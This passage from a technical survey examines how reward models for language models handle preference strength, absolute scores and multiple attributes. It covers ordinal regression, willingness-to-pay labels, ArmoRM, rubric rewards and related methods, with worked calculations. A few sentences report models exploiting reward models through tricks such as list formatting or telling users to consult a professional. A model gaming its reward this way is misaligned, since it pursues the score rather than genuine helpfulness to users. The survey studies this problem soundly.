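| Slightly better | 1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 65% | 0.62 |

The margins and probabilities rise in equal steps, but the gaps in the last column do not. In that column, the step from "better" to "significantly better" is about 2.5 times the step from "negligibly" to "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these methods includes a model of how raters choose labels, so there is no principled way to set the numbers.

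### Learning the boundaries between labels

Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap s between two responses with some random error, and picks a label according to where her impression falls between a series of thresholds. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", then

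P(the label is at least as strong as label k) = σ(s − tₖ).

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 4, and the gap between two responses is 2. Raters then call the first response "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 50% and "slightly better" 20%. In the remaining 18% they see no difference or prefer the other response. Training adjusts the thresholds and the rewards together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The method doesn't assume equal steps between labels, and in this example "better" covers a range of gaps 2.5 times as wide as "slightly better".

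The model assumes that raters' errors have the same spread for every pair, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and that the thresholds between labels are the same for every prompt. The second assumption is doubtful. A rater may call one poem "much better" than another because the difference is large for poems, and use the same label for a medical answer that avoids a fatal mistake. The fitted model would then estimate similar gaps in score for both pairs. The strongest label also covers every difference above the last threshold, so a rater cannot report that one "much better" difference is a hundred times as large as another.

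The labels can also fail to determine the unit. Suppose the model has placed every pair between the correct thresholds. Doubling all the rewards and thresholds moves each gap further from the nearest threshold, so every observed label becomes more probable. Each further doubling improves the fit again, so there is no best solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. The strength of the penalty then helps to determine the unit. Because the thresholds are squared, the penalty shrinks the outermost ones most, which may change the spacing between labels.

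They trained reward models from three language models on two data sets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and compared ordinal regression with margins, weights and probabilities. Their best version uses the same thresholds whichever response comes first. It had the highest average score in 7 of 12 comparisons on two benchmarks, so its advantage is inconsistent. Both benchmarks test only whether the reward model ranks the better response higher, which a model can do perfectly even if the gaps between its scores are wrong.

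One of their experiments shows how little such a benchmark depends on strength. They moved every label in the training data one step up or down at random, and accuracy on RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks, was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They present this as robustness to noise, but it also means that the benchmark can't be used to check whether the strength labels were right.

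A better test is whether the model predicts the labels themselves. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordinal regression model predicted the exact label for 29.7% and came within one step for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained by the older methods. The best of these, trained with margins, predicted the exact label for 16.1% and came within one step for 48.7%. Always predicting a tie would beat the older methods, because the averaged label in this data set is a tie for about 22% of pairs and a tie or "slightly better" for about 55%. Ordinal regression does moderately better than always predicting a tie.

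Afsharrad and colleagues also report that ordinal regression makes smaller mistakes. When a model ranked two responses wrongly, the average gap between their scores was 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for ordinal regression. These figures can't yet be compared meaningfully, because the two models have different units and the penalty on thresholds keeps one of those units small. Dividing each model's gaps on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap would remove the units.

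### Scores for single answers

Raters can also score each response separately. In Wang and colleagues' study, raters scored each of two responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness before comparing them. Developers usually train models on such scores by regression, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. This assumes that going from 0 to 1 is as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4. But each score is meaningful on its own, so developers can, for example, discard every response scored below 3 without comparing it with others.

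Wang and colleagues collected both helpfulness scores and comparison labels for the same responses. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the comparison label. Slight preferences most often went with a difference of one point, and strong preferences went with a difference of three or four points in 93.4% of cases.

A correlation this high suggests that the steps on the two scales are roughly proportional, but it doesn't show that the steps on either scale represent equal differences in value. If raters compress large improvements on both scales, the two will still agree. The judgements were also not independent, since a rater who has just given two responses a 4 and a 1 is likely to call the first one much better.

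Some preferences also didn't show up in the scores. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale gives many unequal answers the same score, and raters can see the difference when they compare the answers side by side. This could also explain why Wang and colleagues got poor results in early experiments with Bradley-Terry models trained on comparisons derived from scores.

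They then trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting from the same language model of 70 billion parameters. The results on RewardBench were:

| Training method | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with weights | 93.7 |

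Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses information about strength. The table supports this only for weights, since margins use the same information but gained nothing over plain Bradley-Terry. They also conclude that scores and comparisons complement each other, because training on both gave the best result. These findings are again about ranking, so they show that strength labels help a model order responses, but not that the distances between its rewards are right.

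Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4. After a further adjustment that raised its accuracy to 94.1, the best Bradley-Terry model gave the benchmark's responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues point out that such a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

### Why two anchors identify both a mean and a spread

Absolute judgements can also help with differences in noise. In Thurstone's full model, the impressions of each response have their own mean r and standard deviation s. The model can therefore represent an answer that divides opinion, but comparisons alone determine its parameters less fully than those of the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number doesn't change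 any predicted choice. Since comparisons never link two prompts, we could even use a different multiplier for each prompt, so their units would be unrelated.

Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are fixed levels of quality that apply to all responses. One separates bad answers from acceptable ones, and the other separates acceptable answers from good ones. Call their values τ₁ and τ₂. The probability that an impression of a response is above the first anchor is Φ((r − τ₁)/s), and likewise for the second. If we know these probabilities, we can look up the matching values z₁ and z₂ of the normal distribution, which gives two equations:

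r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting one from the other removes r, so

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose we set the anchors at 0 and 1. If 93% of impressions of a response are above the lower anchor and 31% are above the upper one, then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is −0.5. The spread is 1/(z₁ − z₂) = 0.5, and the mean is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the percentages for another response are 77% and 40%, its mean is also 0.75 but its spread is 1. With only the lower anchor, we would know only that the first response's mean is 1.5 spreads above 0. Its mean could be 0.75 with a spread of 0.5, or 1.5 with a spread of 1.

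The anchors work like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Giving them values sets the zero and the unit, so every response is measured in the same unit whatever its prompt. The method assumes that impressions follow a normal distribution, but not that bad, acceptable and good are equally spaced. It also assumes that "good" means the same level of value for a poem as for medical advice. If people set a higher standard for medical advice, the scale is wrong for comparing responses across the two prompts.

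Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four data sets in which people or AI judges disagree. However, preference data sets rarely contain absolute labels, so the researchers created them from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. They labelled a response as above the upper anchor if its score was in a fixed top fraction of the data. The unit therefore depends on another model's scores and on the mix of responses in the data set. Each score is also either above or below an anchor, whereas people's impressions vary, so the fitted spread may partly reflect how hard the other model's scores are to predict. Asking several human raters whether each response is acceptable and whether it is good would test the method more directly.

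*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses similar labels of good, normal and bad. Its reward model gives a probability to each whole-number rating a response might deserve, and training on the labels shifts probability towards the matching part of the rating scale. Training on comparisons uses only the probability that one response's rating is higher than the other's, which depends on the order of the ratings and not on the spacing between them. A developer who averages the ratings into a single reward, however, is assuming that they are equally spaced.

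### Strength from response times and agreement

Strength labels take extra work, and raters may be poor judges of their own preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore infers preference strength from other signals, such as response time. People often decide faster when their preference is stronger, but some raters are faster than others. ResponseRank therefore ranks comparisons only within groups where the signal should have a consistent meaning, such as one rater's judgements. If a rater took 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds over three comparisons, the method uses only the order of these times, so a half-second gap needn't represent a fixed difference in preference strength.

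The method then trains the model to reproduce the ranking, which it treats as a series of picks, strongest preference first. The chance of picking a comparison with reward gap d is exp(d) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the gaps not yet picked. The correct ranking always ends with a dummy entry whose gap is 0. If the model prefers the rejected response in a comparison, the gap is negative and the model wrongly places that comparison below the dummy. With gaps of 2 and 1, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of about 49%, and the ranking with the two comparisons swapped about 22%. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to that of the Bradley-Terry model.

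Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that rankings of differences like these can determine an interval scale if they are complete and consistent. Typical preference data are far from complete, because most responses appear in only one pair. The spacing on the scale then depends largely on the formula for the picks and on how the network generalises from one response to another.

In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. To check whether it had learned the spacing, Kaufmann and colleagues drew random pairs of items and correlated the true distances between their utilities with the predicted distances. This correlation suits an interval scale because changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect it, but it can be high even when the spacing is wrong enough to matter. For example, it is about 0.91 for the earlier rewards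 of 0, 1 and 3 and their square roots if all three responses are equally common, even though taking square roots reversed which of two models had the higher mean.

Real judgements gave mixed results. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. The researchers ranked the comparisons by one signal at a time and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

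- Response times, ranked separately for each rater, performed poorly. The raters had also filled in other fields while the clock was running, which may have hidden any effect.
- Stated strength, recorded as "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which is within the range of chance (p = 0.414).
- Agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points.

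The most successful signal, agreement among four raters, adds the least information beyond choice frequencies because it is itself a rough frequency. All four raters would probably reject an obvious spelling mistake as readily as dangerous advice. The result is good evidence that developers should keep every rater's vote instead of only the majority choice, but it doesn't show that agreement measures how much a difference matters.

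### How much would you pay for the better answer?

Whitfill and Slocum object to graded labels because a difference of five grades need not be worth five times a difference of one. They propose measuring willingness to pay instead, which economists have long used to value goods without a market price. A rater states the most she would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one.

The reward model then minimises

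( r(better) − r(worse) − w )²,

where w is the stated amount. If several raters value the same improvement, the best-fitting gap is their average amount, while under the Bradley-Terry model it is the log-odds of their choices. A correction worth 100 and one worth 0.2 therefore get gaps of 100 and 0.2, even if raters choose the better response equally often in both cases. Because the data are no longer only wins and losses, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data and correctly stated amounts, the method selects the best feasible model.

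Five paid labellers made more than 25,000 judgements of responses from two existing data sets. They reported that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer per item than choosing the better response. For some items, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's values by the standard deviation of those values to reduce differences in how people use the scale.

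In one example from the data with a high value (6.34), the prompt asked for common data structures. One response listed several, and the other consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so a file conversion had probably destroyed the original response. In an example with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

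Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments that compare ordinary DPO with a version fitted to the stated values.

The first used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge which whole model they preferred. The version fitted to stated values favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. This is the most direct evidence in the study, because it tests whether the stated values predict trade-offs between prompts. Its main weakness is that Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Weighing three prompts is also much easier than weighing thousands.

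In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards. DPO was trained only on which response had the higher reward, while the new method was also trained on the size of the difference. The new method's gain in mean true reward over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's. However, the labels contained no errors, so DPO could learn only the order of the rewards from them. With noisy labels, it could also have inferred something about the size of the differences. The experiment shows that exact preference strengths are useful when available, but not that people can supply them. The "true" rewards were also a reward model's scores, and it is in doubt whether the gaps between such scores measure how much better one response is.

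The third experiment used the labellers' real judgements to train a language model of 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | DPO | Fitted to stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
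| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated importance and sorted the pairs into substance and style. Arena-Hard estimates how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is 2.1 wins per hundred comparisons, and they report no margin of error for it.

The new method does slightly better on substance and clearly worse on style, as one would expect if training shifted effort towards valuable improvements. Whitfill and Slocum argue that DPO wastes effort on style, but a developer whose users care about tone might see the worse style as a loss. The style figures could also come from very few pairs, since six and five out of nine would give exactly these percentages.

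Overall, both methods ranked the responses little better than chance. The results also changed a lot with the penalty strength β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the scores in the first row were 50% for DPO and 65% for the new method. With β at 0.25, both were 34%. The new method stayed ahead on both weighted measures at all three settings, which is some evidence that it does better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

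Whitfill and Slocum also checked how well each method predicted stated values for new pairs. The squared error was 56% smaller for the method trained on such values. The comparison favours that method, because DPO was neither given the stated values nor trained to predict them. Squared error also penalises a model whose gaps are in the wrong unit, even if their proportions are right. A fairer test would rescale each model's gaps to best fit the stated values, then compare the remaining errors.

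Labellers stated hypothetical payments and never had to pay them. If they exaggerate every payment by the same factor, only the unit changes. The spacing between answers is wrong only if they exaggerate some kinds of improvement more than others, for instance because putting a low price on safety feels irresponsible. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds real and hypothetical payments broadly similar, but that research concerns other goods.

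They also rely on value being linear in money, so that an improvement priced at $5 is worth five times as much as one priced at $1. This is plausible for small sums but less so for an answer that could prevent a serious injury, because a person can pay only a limited amount, however severe the harm. Prices are therefore most likely to understate the largest differences, which matter most to the argument for measuring strength.

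Agreement between labellers was also limited, at about 67% on a small set of pairs that more than one labeller judged. Every other item had only one labeller, so averaging could not reduce the errors in individual prices.

None of these experiments tests whether the amounts form an interval scale. Testing this would require a labeller to price the improvements from A to B, from B to C and from A to C on separate occasions, without seeing her earlier answers. If she would pay $1 for each of the first two but only $1.20 for the third, no set of rewards fits all three prices.

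## How do reward models combine several attributes?

Raters can score a response on several named attributes instead of judging it as a whole. Developers then train a model to predict these scores and choose a rule for combining them into one reward. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which has the same form as an additive representation. But its part-worths come from rating scales and from weights that developers choose or fit, whereas conjoint measurement derives them from the trade-offs that raters accept.

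### From ratings to a weighted sum

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) documents the whole process. The researchers hired about 1,000 raters in the United States and published scores for two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The last two columns show the weights the researchers later gave these attributes in reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters.

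| Attribute | A score of 0 | A score of 4 | Weight (70B) | Weight (340B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the point of the request | Does exactly what the user wanted | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | Completely wrong | Correct, with nothing necessary missing | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and consistent | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | Language a child understands | Language of an expert | 0.55 | 0.47 |
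| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long and wordy for the prompt | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Each reward model predicts five scores, one for each attribute, and the researchers train it by regression on the raters' scores. To compare two responses, they multiply each predicted score by its attribute's weight and add up the results for each response.

A weighted sum is stricter than an additive representation because it makes every step on an attribute worth the same, while an additive representation allows any part-worth for each level. Wang and colleagues call the scores ordinal when they explain how they measured agreement between raters, but regression and weighted sums both depend on the spacing between scores.

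The assumption of equal steps is especially doubtful for verbosity. With a negative weight, the shortest response always scores highest if the other attribute scores are the same. Someone who prefers medium-length answers could have part-worths of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 for the five levels, which no single weight can reproduce.

The five attributes also overlap. The rating guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so raters already combine the other attributes when they score it. Across responses, helpfulness correlates with correctness at 0.94. A sum that includes both counts correctness twice, directly and through helpfulness.

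Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, then reported the models' accuracy on the same benchmark. Five weights can't overfit 2,985 test items much. The bigger problem is that the benchmark records only which response is better, so many sets of weights do about equally well. Helpfulness and correctness usually rise together, so moving weight from one to the other seldom changes which response wins. Helpfulness has 0.81 times the weight of correctness in the smaller model and 0.41 times in the larger one. Both models predict the same ratings, so these weights can't both measure how much people care about helpfulness.

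For training, the researchers used yet another reward, which dropped complexity and verbosity: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The benchmark result is for the five-attribute sum, which they did not optimise.

The separate attributes may add little to ranking once raters have given an overall score. In their later study of graded labels, Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The five-attribute model scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and the helpfulness model scored 93.0.

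### Why weights mean nothing without units

Suppose response A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity, and response B scores 3 for both. With equal weights, A gets 5 and B gets 6, so B wins.

Now suppose the standard deviation across the data is 0.5 for correctness scores and 2 for clarity scores. A developer might divide each score by its attribute's standard deviation to put the attributes on a common scale. A's total is then 4/0.5 + 1/2 = 8.5 and B's is 3/0.5 + 3/2 = 7.5, so A ranks higher.

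Both calculations weight the attributes equally, but a point of correctness is worth one point of clarity in the first and four in the second. A weight is an amount of reward per unit of score, so its meaning depends on the unit. "Correctness and clarity matter equally" doesn't specify the units, so it isn't enough to determine which response is better.

A measured trade-off can show which of two responses, A and B, is better. Suppose a rater finds a response with A's scores, correctness 4 and clarity 1, exactly as good as one with correctness 3 and clarity 4. The second response is as correct as B and clearer, so A is better than B, whatever units we use and however the steps of clarity are spaced.

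If we also assume equal steps, the tie determines the ratio of the weights. One point of correctness is worth three points of clarity, so the weights for the raw scores are 3 for correctness and 1 for clarity, and A wins by 13 to 12. For the standardised scores, the same trade-off gives weights of 1.5 and 2, and the totals are again 13 and 12. Clarity now has the larger weight, although the preference is the same.

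Standardising scores can imply an arbitrary trade-off between attributes, as two data sets show. HelpSteer and its successor, HelpSteer2, used the same five attributes and similar guidelines. The standard deviations were 0.99 for correctness and 0.77 for coherence in HelpSteer, and 1.27 and 0.65 in HelpSteer2. With equal weights on standardised scores, a point of correctness would be worth 0.77 points of coherence in HelpSteer but only 0.51 in HelpSteer2. This change would come from the mix of responses, since stronger language models wrote those in HelpSteer2 and nearly all of them were coherent.

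### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed weight for safety is hard to justify when some prompts invite dangerous answers and others ask for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that adjusts the weight of each attribute to the prompt. It predicts scores for 19 attributes drawn from eight data sets. A small additional network, called a gating network, takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1.

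Suppose one response scores 4 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and another scores 2 for safety and 4 for helpfulness. If a prompt about poisons gets weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, the first response has the higher weighted sum, 3.4 to 2.4. If an algebra prompt gets weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the second response has the higher sum, 3.8 to 1.3.

Such a reversal doesn't violate independence, which concerns the attributes of responses to the same prompt. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is still a weighted sum with equal steps, so it can't represent a rater who cares about clarity only when an answer is correct.

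Because the weights must sum to 1, a response that gains one point on every attribute gains exactly one unit of reward on any prompt, apart from a correction for length. The gating network can make safety matter more than helpfulness on a medical prompt, but it can't make the medical prompt as a whole matter more than a request for a limerick. Whitfill and Slocum's common unit requires the reward model to represent both the importance of each attribute within a prompt and the importance of one prompt relative to another.

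The correction for length is necessary because most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel this. Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing the multiple that makes the correlation with verbosity zero on a reference data set. This treats the whole association as bias, so if longer answers in that data set are also more complete, the correction removes some of the reward for completeness too.

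The researchers trained the gating network by keeping the attribute predictions fixed and fitting the weights to overall comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. This resembles conjoint analysis because the weights come from choices between whole responses. The weights therefore reflect both how much each attribute matters to raters and how reliably they notice it, which can differ.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. The published comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights on the same 19 attributes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting the weights to the prompt.

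### A decision tree

In January 2025 Min Li replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree. He adapted an existing reward model to predict the five HelpSteer2 scores. For each pair of responses, he subtracted one's predicted scores from the other's, and the tree used the five differences to predict which response raters had preferred.

The tree applies up to three tests in a row, such as whether the difference in helpfulness exceeds some threshold. The results lead to one of at most eight end points. Each end point gives how often raters chose the first response among the training pairs that reached it. When Li fitted a tree to the human ratings themselves, it split first on helpfulness, then on correctness and then on coherence. This order doesn't show that raters give helpfulness lexical priority, since helpfulness is already an overall rating.

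A tree doesn't require the effects of different attributes to be additive, because the effect of coherence can depend on the difference in correctness. But it does treat the scores within each attribute as equally spaced. A rise in correctness from 0 to 1 counts the same as a rise from 3 to 4, because both give a difference of 1.

The output is a probability for a pair of responses, and such probabilities may not fit any reward for single responses. Suppose a tree picks the more helpful response if helpfulness differs by more than 1, and otherwise the more coherent one:

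| Response | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 2.8 | 3 |
| C | 3.6 | 2 |

Response A beats response B, and B beats response C, because the helpfulness scores in each pair are close, so the more coherent response wins. But C beats A, because its helpfulness score is 1.6 points higher. No set of rewards can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A developer could still compare every response with one fixed reference and use the probability of winning as the reward. This reward would order the responses consistently, but it could take at most eight different values.

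Li's larger model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the reward model he adapted. He changed both the training data and how scores are combined, so the tree may not account for the whole improvement. The benchmark also presents responses in pairs, which suits a model that can only compare pairs.

### Training overall and attribute scores together

Developers have far more overall comparisons than attribute ratings, and an ordinary reward model learns only from the comparisons. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested such models on six dimensions of preference and found that the models were poor at capturing several at once.

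Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, propose learning from both kinds of data together. Their model has one language model and two output layers, or heads. One head gives an overall reward and the other gives the attribute scores. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) + Σ (predicted score − rater's score)².

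The first term uses the comparisons and the second uses the ratings, which may come from entirely different prompts. Both terms update the shared language model, so training on one kind of data can improve the head trained on the other.

The method makes attribute scores much more accurate when ratings are scarce. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the average attribute score ranked 79.9% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 66.0% for a model trained only on the ratings. The method also improved the overall head, whose accuracy in a smaller model with the same data was 71.0%, compared with 64.2% for a model trained only on comparisons.

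The paper also claims that a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms one ten times its size. The claim rests on scores of 89.0 and 88.8 on a benchmark of about 3,000 items, where each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.6. The smaller model was also trained on 40,000 extra comparisons and used a gating network like ArmoRM's. The result shows that joint training can make up for a model's smaller size, but not that the smaller model is better.

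Zhang and colleagues also optimised language models against these rewards on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. As optimisation continued, responses scored by a separate "gold" reward model kept improving under joint training but sometimes got worse under competing methods. This is some evidence that attribute ratings make a reward harder to exploit, although the gold model is only a proxy for human judgement.

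One of their theorems relates the two heads. If m is a response's average attribute score and r its overall reward, then

m ≥ c·r − ε,

where c and ε are constants. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 1. A response with an overall reward of 4 must have an average attribute score of at least 1, and a response with a reward of 2 must have one of at least 0. Their actual averages could be 1 and 3, so that the response with the higher overall reward has the worse attributes. The theorem also assumes that the model's internal features are bounded, which bounds both scores, so some large enough ε always exists. The inequality is informative only if ε is small.

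Combining the heads brings back the problem of units. One version of the model averages the attribute scores, so with HelpSteer2 ratings, wordier responses get higher rewards if nothing else changes. Another version averages the overall reward, which is in log-odds, with the attribute scores, which are in rating points. In such an average, one component can determine almost the entire result. The paper on the software library *reward-lens* (2026) reports that typical gaps between better and worse responses are 0.02 to 0.10 units in ArmoRM but 4 to 10 units in a Skywork reward model of the same size. ArmoRM would have almost no influence on a plain average of those two models' rewards.

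### Directions that get their names afterwards

Researchers can also look for attributes in overall comparisons, without asking anyone to rate each attribute. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. A language model represents each response as a long list of numbers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, the researchers subtract the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward.

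Luo and colleagues named the attributes last, by testing the first 100 directions on benchmarks with labelled categories and finding the direction that did best in each. In one model, direction 9 ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, while an ordinary reward trained on the same comparisons ranked 69.0% correctly. Each category had only a little over 80 items, so picking the best of 100 directions would raise the top score somewhat by luck. But if all 100 ranked pairs at random, the best would be expected to score only about 64%, so luck does not explain the humour result.

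The name "humour" may still be misleading. Direction 9 was also among the best for user-friendliness, and direction 12 was the best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Principal components must be at right angles to each other, but the attributes that people name are often correlated, as helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2.

The directions also depend little on what raters preferred. If a rater had chosen the other response in a pair, the difference z would become −z. The analysis uses products of the entries of z with each other, which stay the same when every entry changes sign. It therefore finds ways in which paired responses differ, whether or not raters care about them. The raters' choices affect the result only through the step that centres the data on zero. Luo and colleagues point out that the sign of each direction is arbitrary, so one must consider both the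 direction and its opposite.

The researchers weight the directions using a small set of one user's preference comparisons. They compute each direction's Bradley-Terry loss on these comparisons and give more weight to directions with a lower loss, because those predict the user's choices better. The weight doesn't measure how much of one attribute the user would give up for another.

### Rewards for being good enough

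A weighted sum lets a high score on one attribute make up for failure on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a transformation that limits this. The derivation starts with a single reward and the goal that the trained model should produce the responses the reference model would give if we kept only the good ones.

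By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y among the good ones is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y),

where π₀ is the reference model. As shown earlier, training with a reward u and a penalty strength β leads to a model proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( u(x, y)/β ).

With β = 1, the two are equal if u is the logarithm of P(good). Other values of β make the selection stricter or looser.

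It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if it beats a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's reward. The transformed reward is therefore

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Subtracting r_ref matters because each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. Moving that zero would change the result of a curved transformation of r alone, but it doesn't change r − r_ref. The transformation also depends on the unit of r, which has to be log-odds, because doubling the rewards would double r − r_ref and change the probability.

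| Reward minus reference | Chance of beating the reference | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | −3.05 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | −0.002 |

Raising the reward from −3 to 0 adds 2.36 to the transformed reward, while raising it from 0 to 3 adds only 0.64. Training therefore focuses more on improving poor responses than on improving good ones.

With several attributes, Wang and colleagues want responses that are good on all of them. If the judgements on different attributes are independent for any given prompt and response, the probability of being good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

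u = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − r_ref,ᵢ).

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 99% and 45%. The log-odds add up to about 4.39 for each response, so a plain sum of rewards scores them equally. But the first has an 81% chance of being good on both attributes, and the second has about a 45% chance. Training on the transformed sum with β = 1 therefore raises the odds of the first response against the second by a factor of 1.8.

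No term in this sum can exceed zero. A response with a 45% chance of being harmless gets −0.80 from that attribute, so its total can't be above −0.80, however helpful it is. It always scores below the balanced response, which has a total of −0.21. The sum thus acts like a requirement that every attribute be good enough, but without a sharp threshold.

The rule is still an additive representation, because each attribute contributes its own term whatever the levels of the others. It differs from a weighted sum in the shape of its part-worths, which level off at the top. As in the earlier example of clarity in correct and incorrect answers, taking logarithms turns an interaction into a sum.

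The independence assumption can fail when some raters are stricter than others on every attribute. If 70% of raters find a response helpful and 70% find it harmless, independence implies that 49% find it both. If the same raters make up both groups, the figure is 70%. Separate rewards for the two attributes can't show which figure is right.

The method still requires choosing a trade-off. It has no weights, but the reference responses play a similar role. A lower reference for helpfulness makes the helpfulness term level off sooner, so training then concentrates on harmlessness. For one experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses, because the best weighted sum had given helpfulness more weight.

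When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness or harmlessness alone, the transformed reward reduced easy tricks for raising rewards, such as turning answers into lists or telling users to consult a professional. When they trained for both, the transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both attributes than the best weighted sum did. In this second comparison, they scored responses with a reward model and counted only those that were good on both attributes, which is what the transformed sum is designed to produce. The comparison shows that the method achieves its stated goal, but not that people share this goal or would accept its trade-offs.

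### Rubrics and the weights of their items

More recent systems often replace general attributes with a rubric, which is a list of requirements for one prompt. A language model acts as judge and decides whether a response meets each item. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

where sᵢ is 1 if item i applies and 0 if it doesn't. Items that describe faults have negative weights, and the result is cut off at 0 and 1.

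Each rubric item is either met or not met, so the scoring rule doesn't need to assume equal steps between levels. But meeting some items can still make up for failing another. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose and 2 points for each of four easier items. A response with the wrong dose that meets all four easier items scores 8/13, or 0.62, which is higher than the 7/13, or 0.54, for a response with the correct dose and only one easier item.

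*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this by marking some items as essential. The reward drops to zero if a response fails one essential item or only partly meets two. Like the earlier rater who valued clarity only in correct answers, this rule breaks independence, so no rescaling can turn it into a sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups items that must all hold before any of them earns points. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents the dependencies between items as a graph, so that a good explanation of a wrong diagnosis, for example, need not earn full credit.

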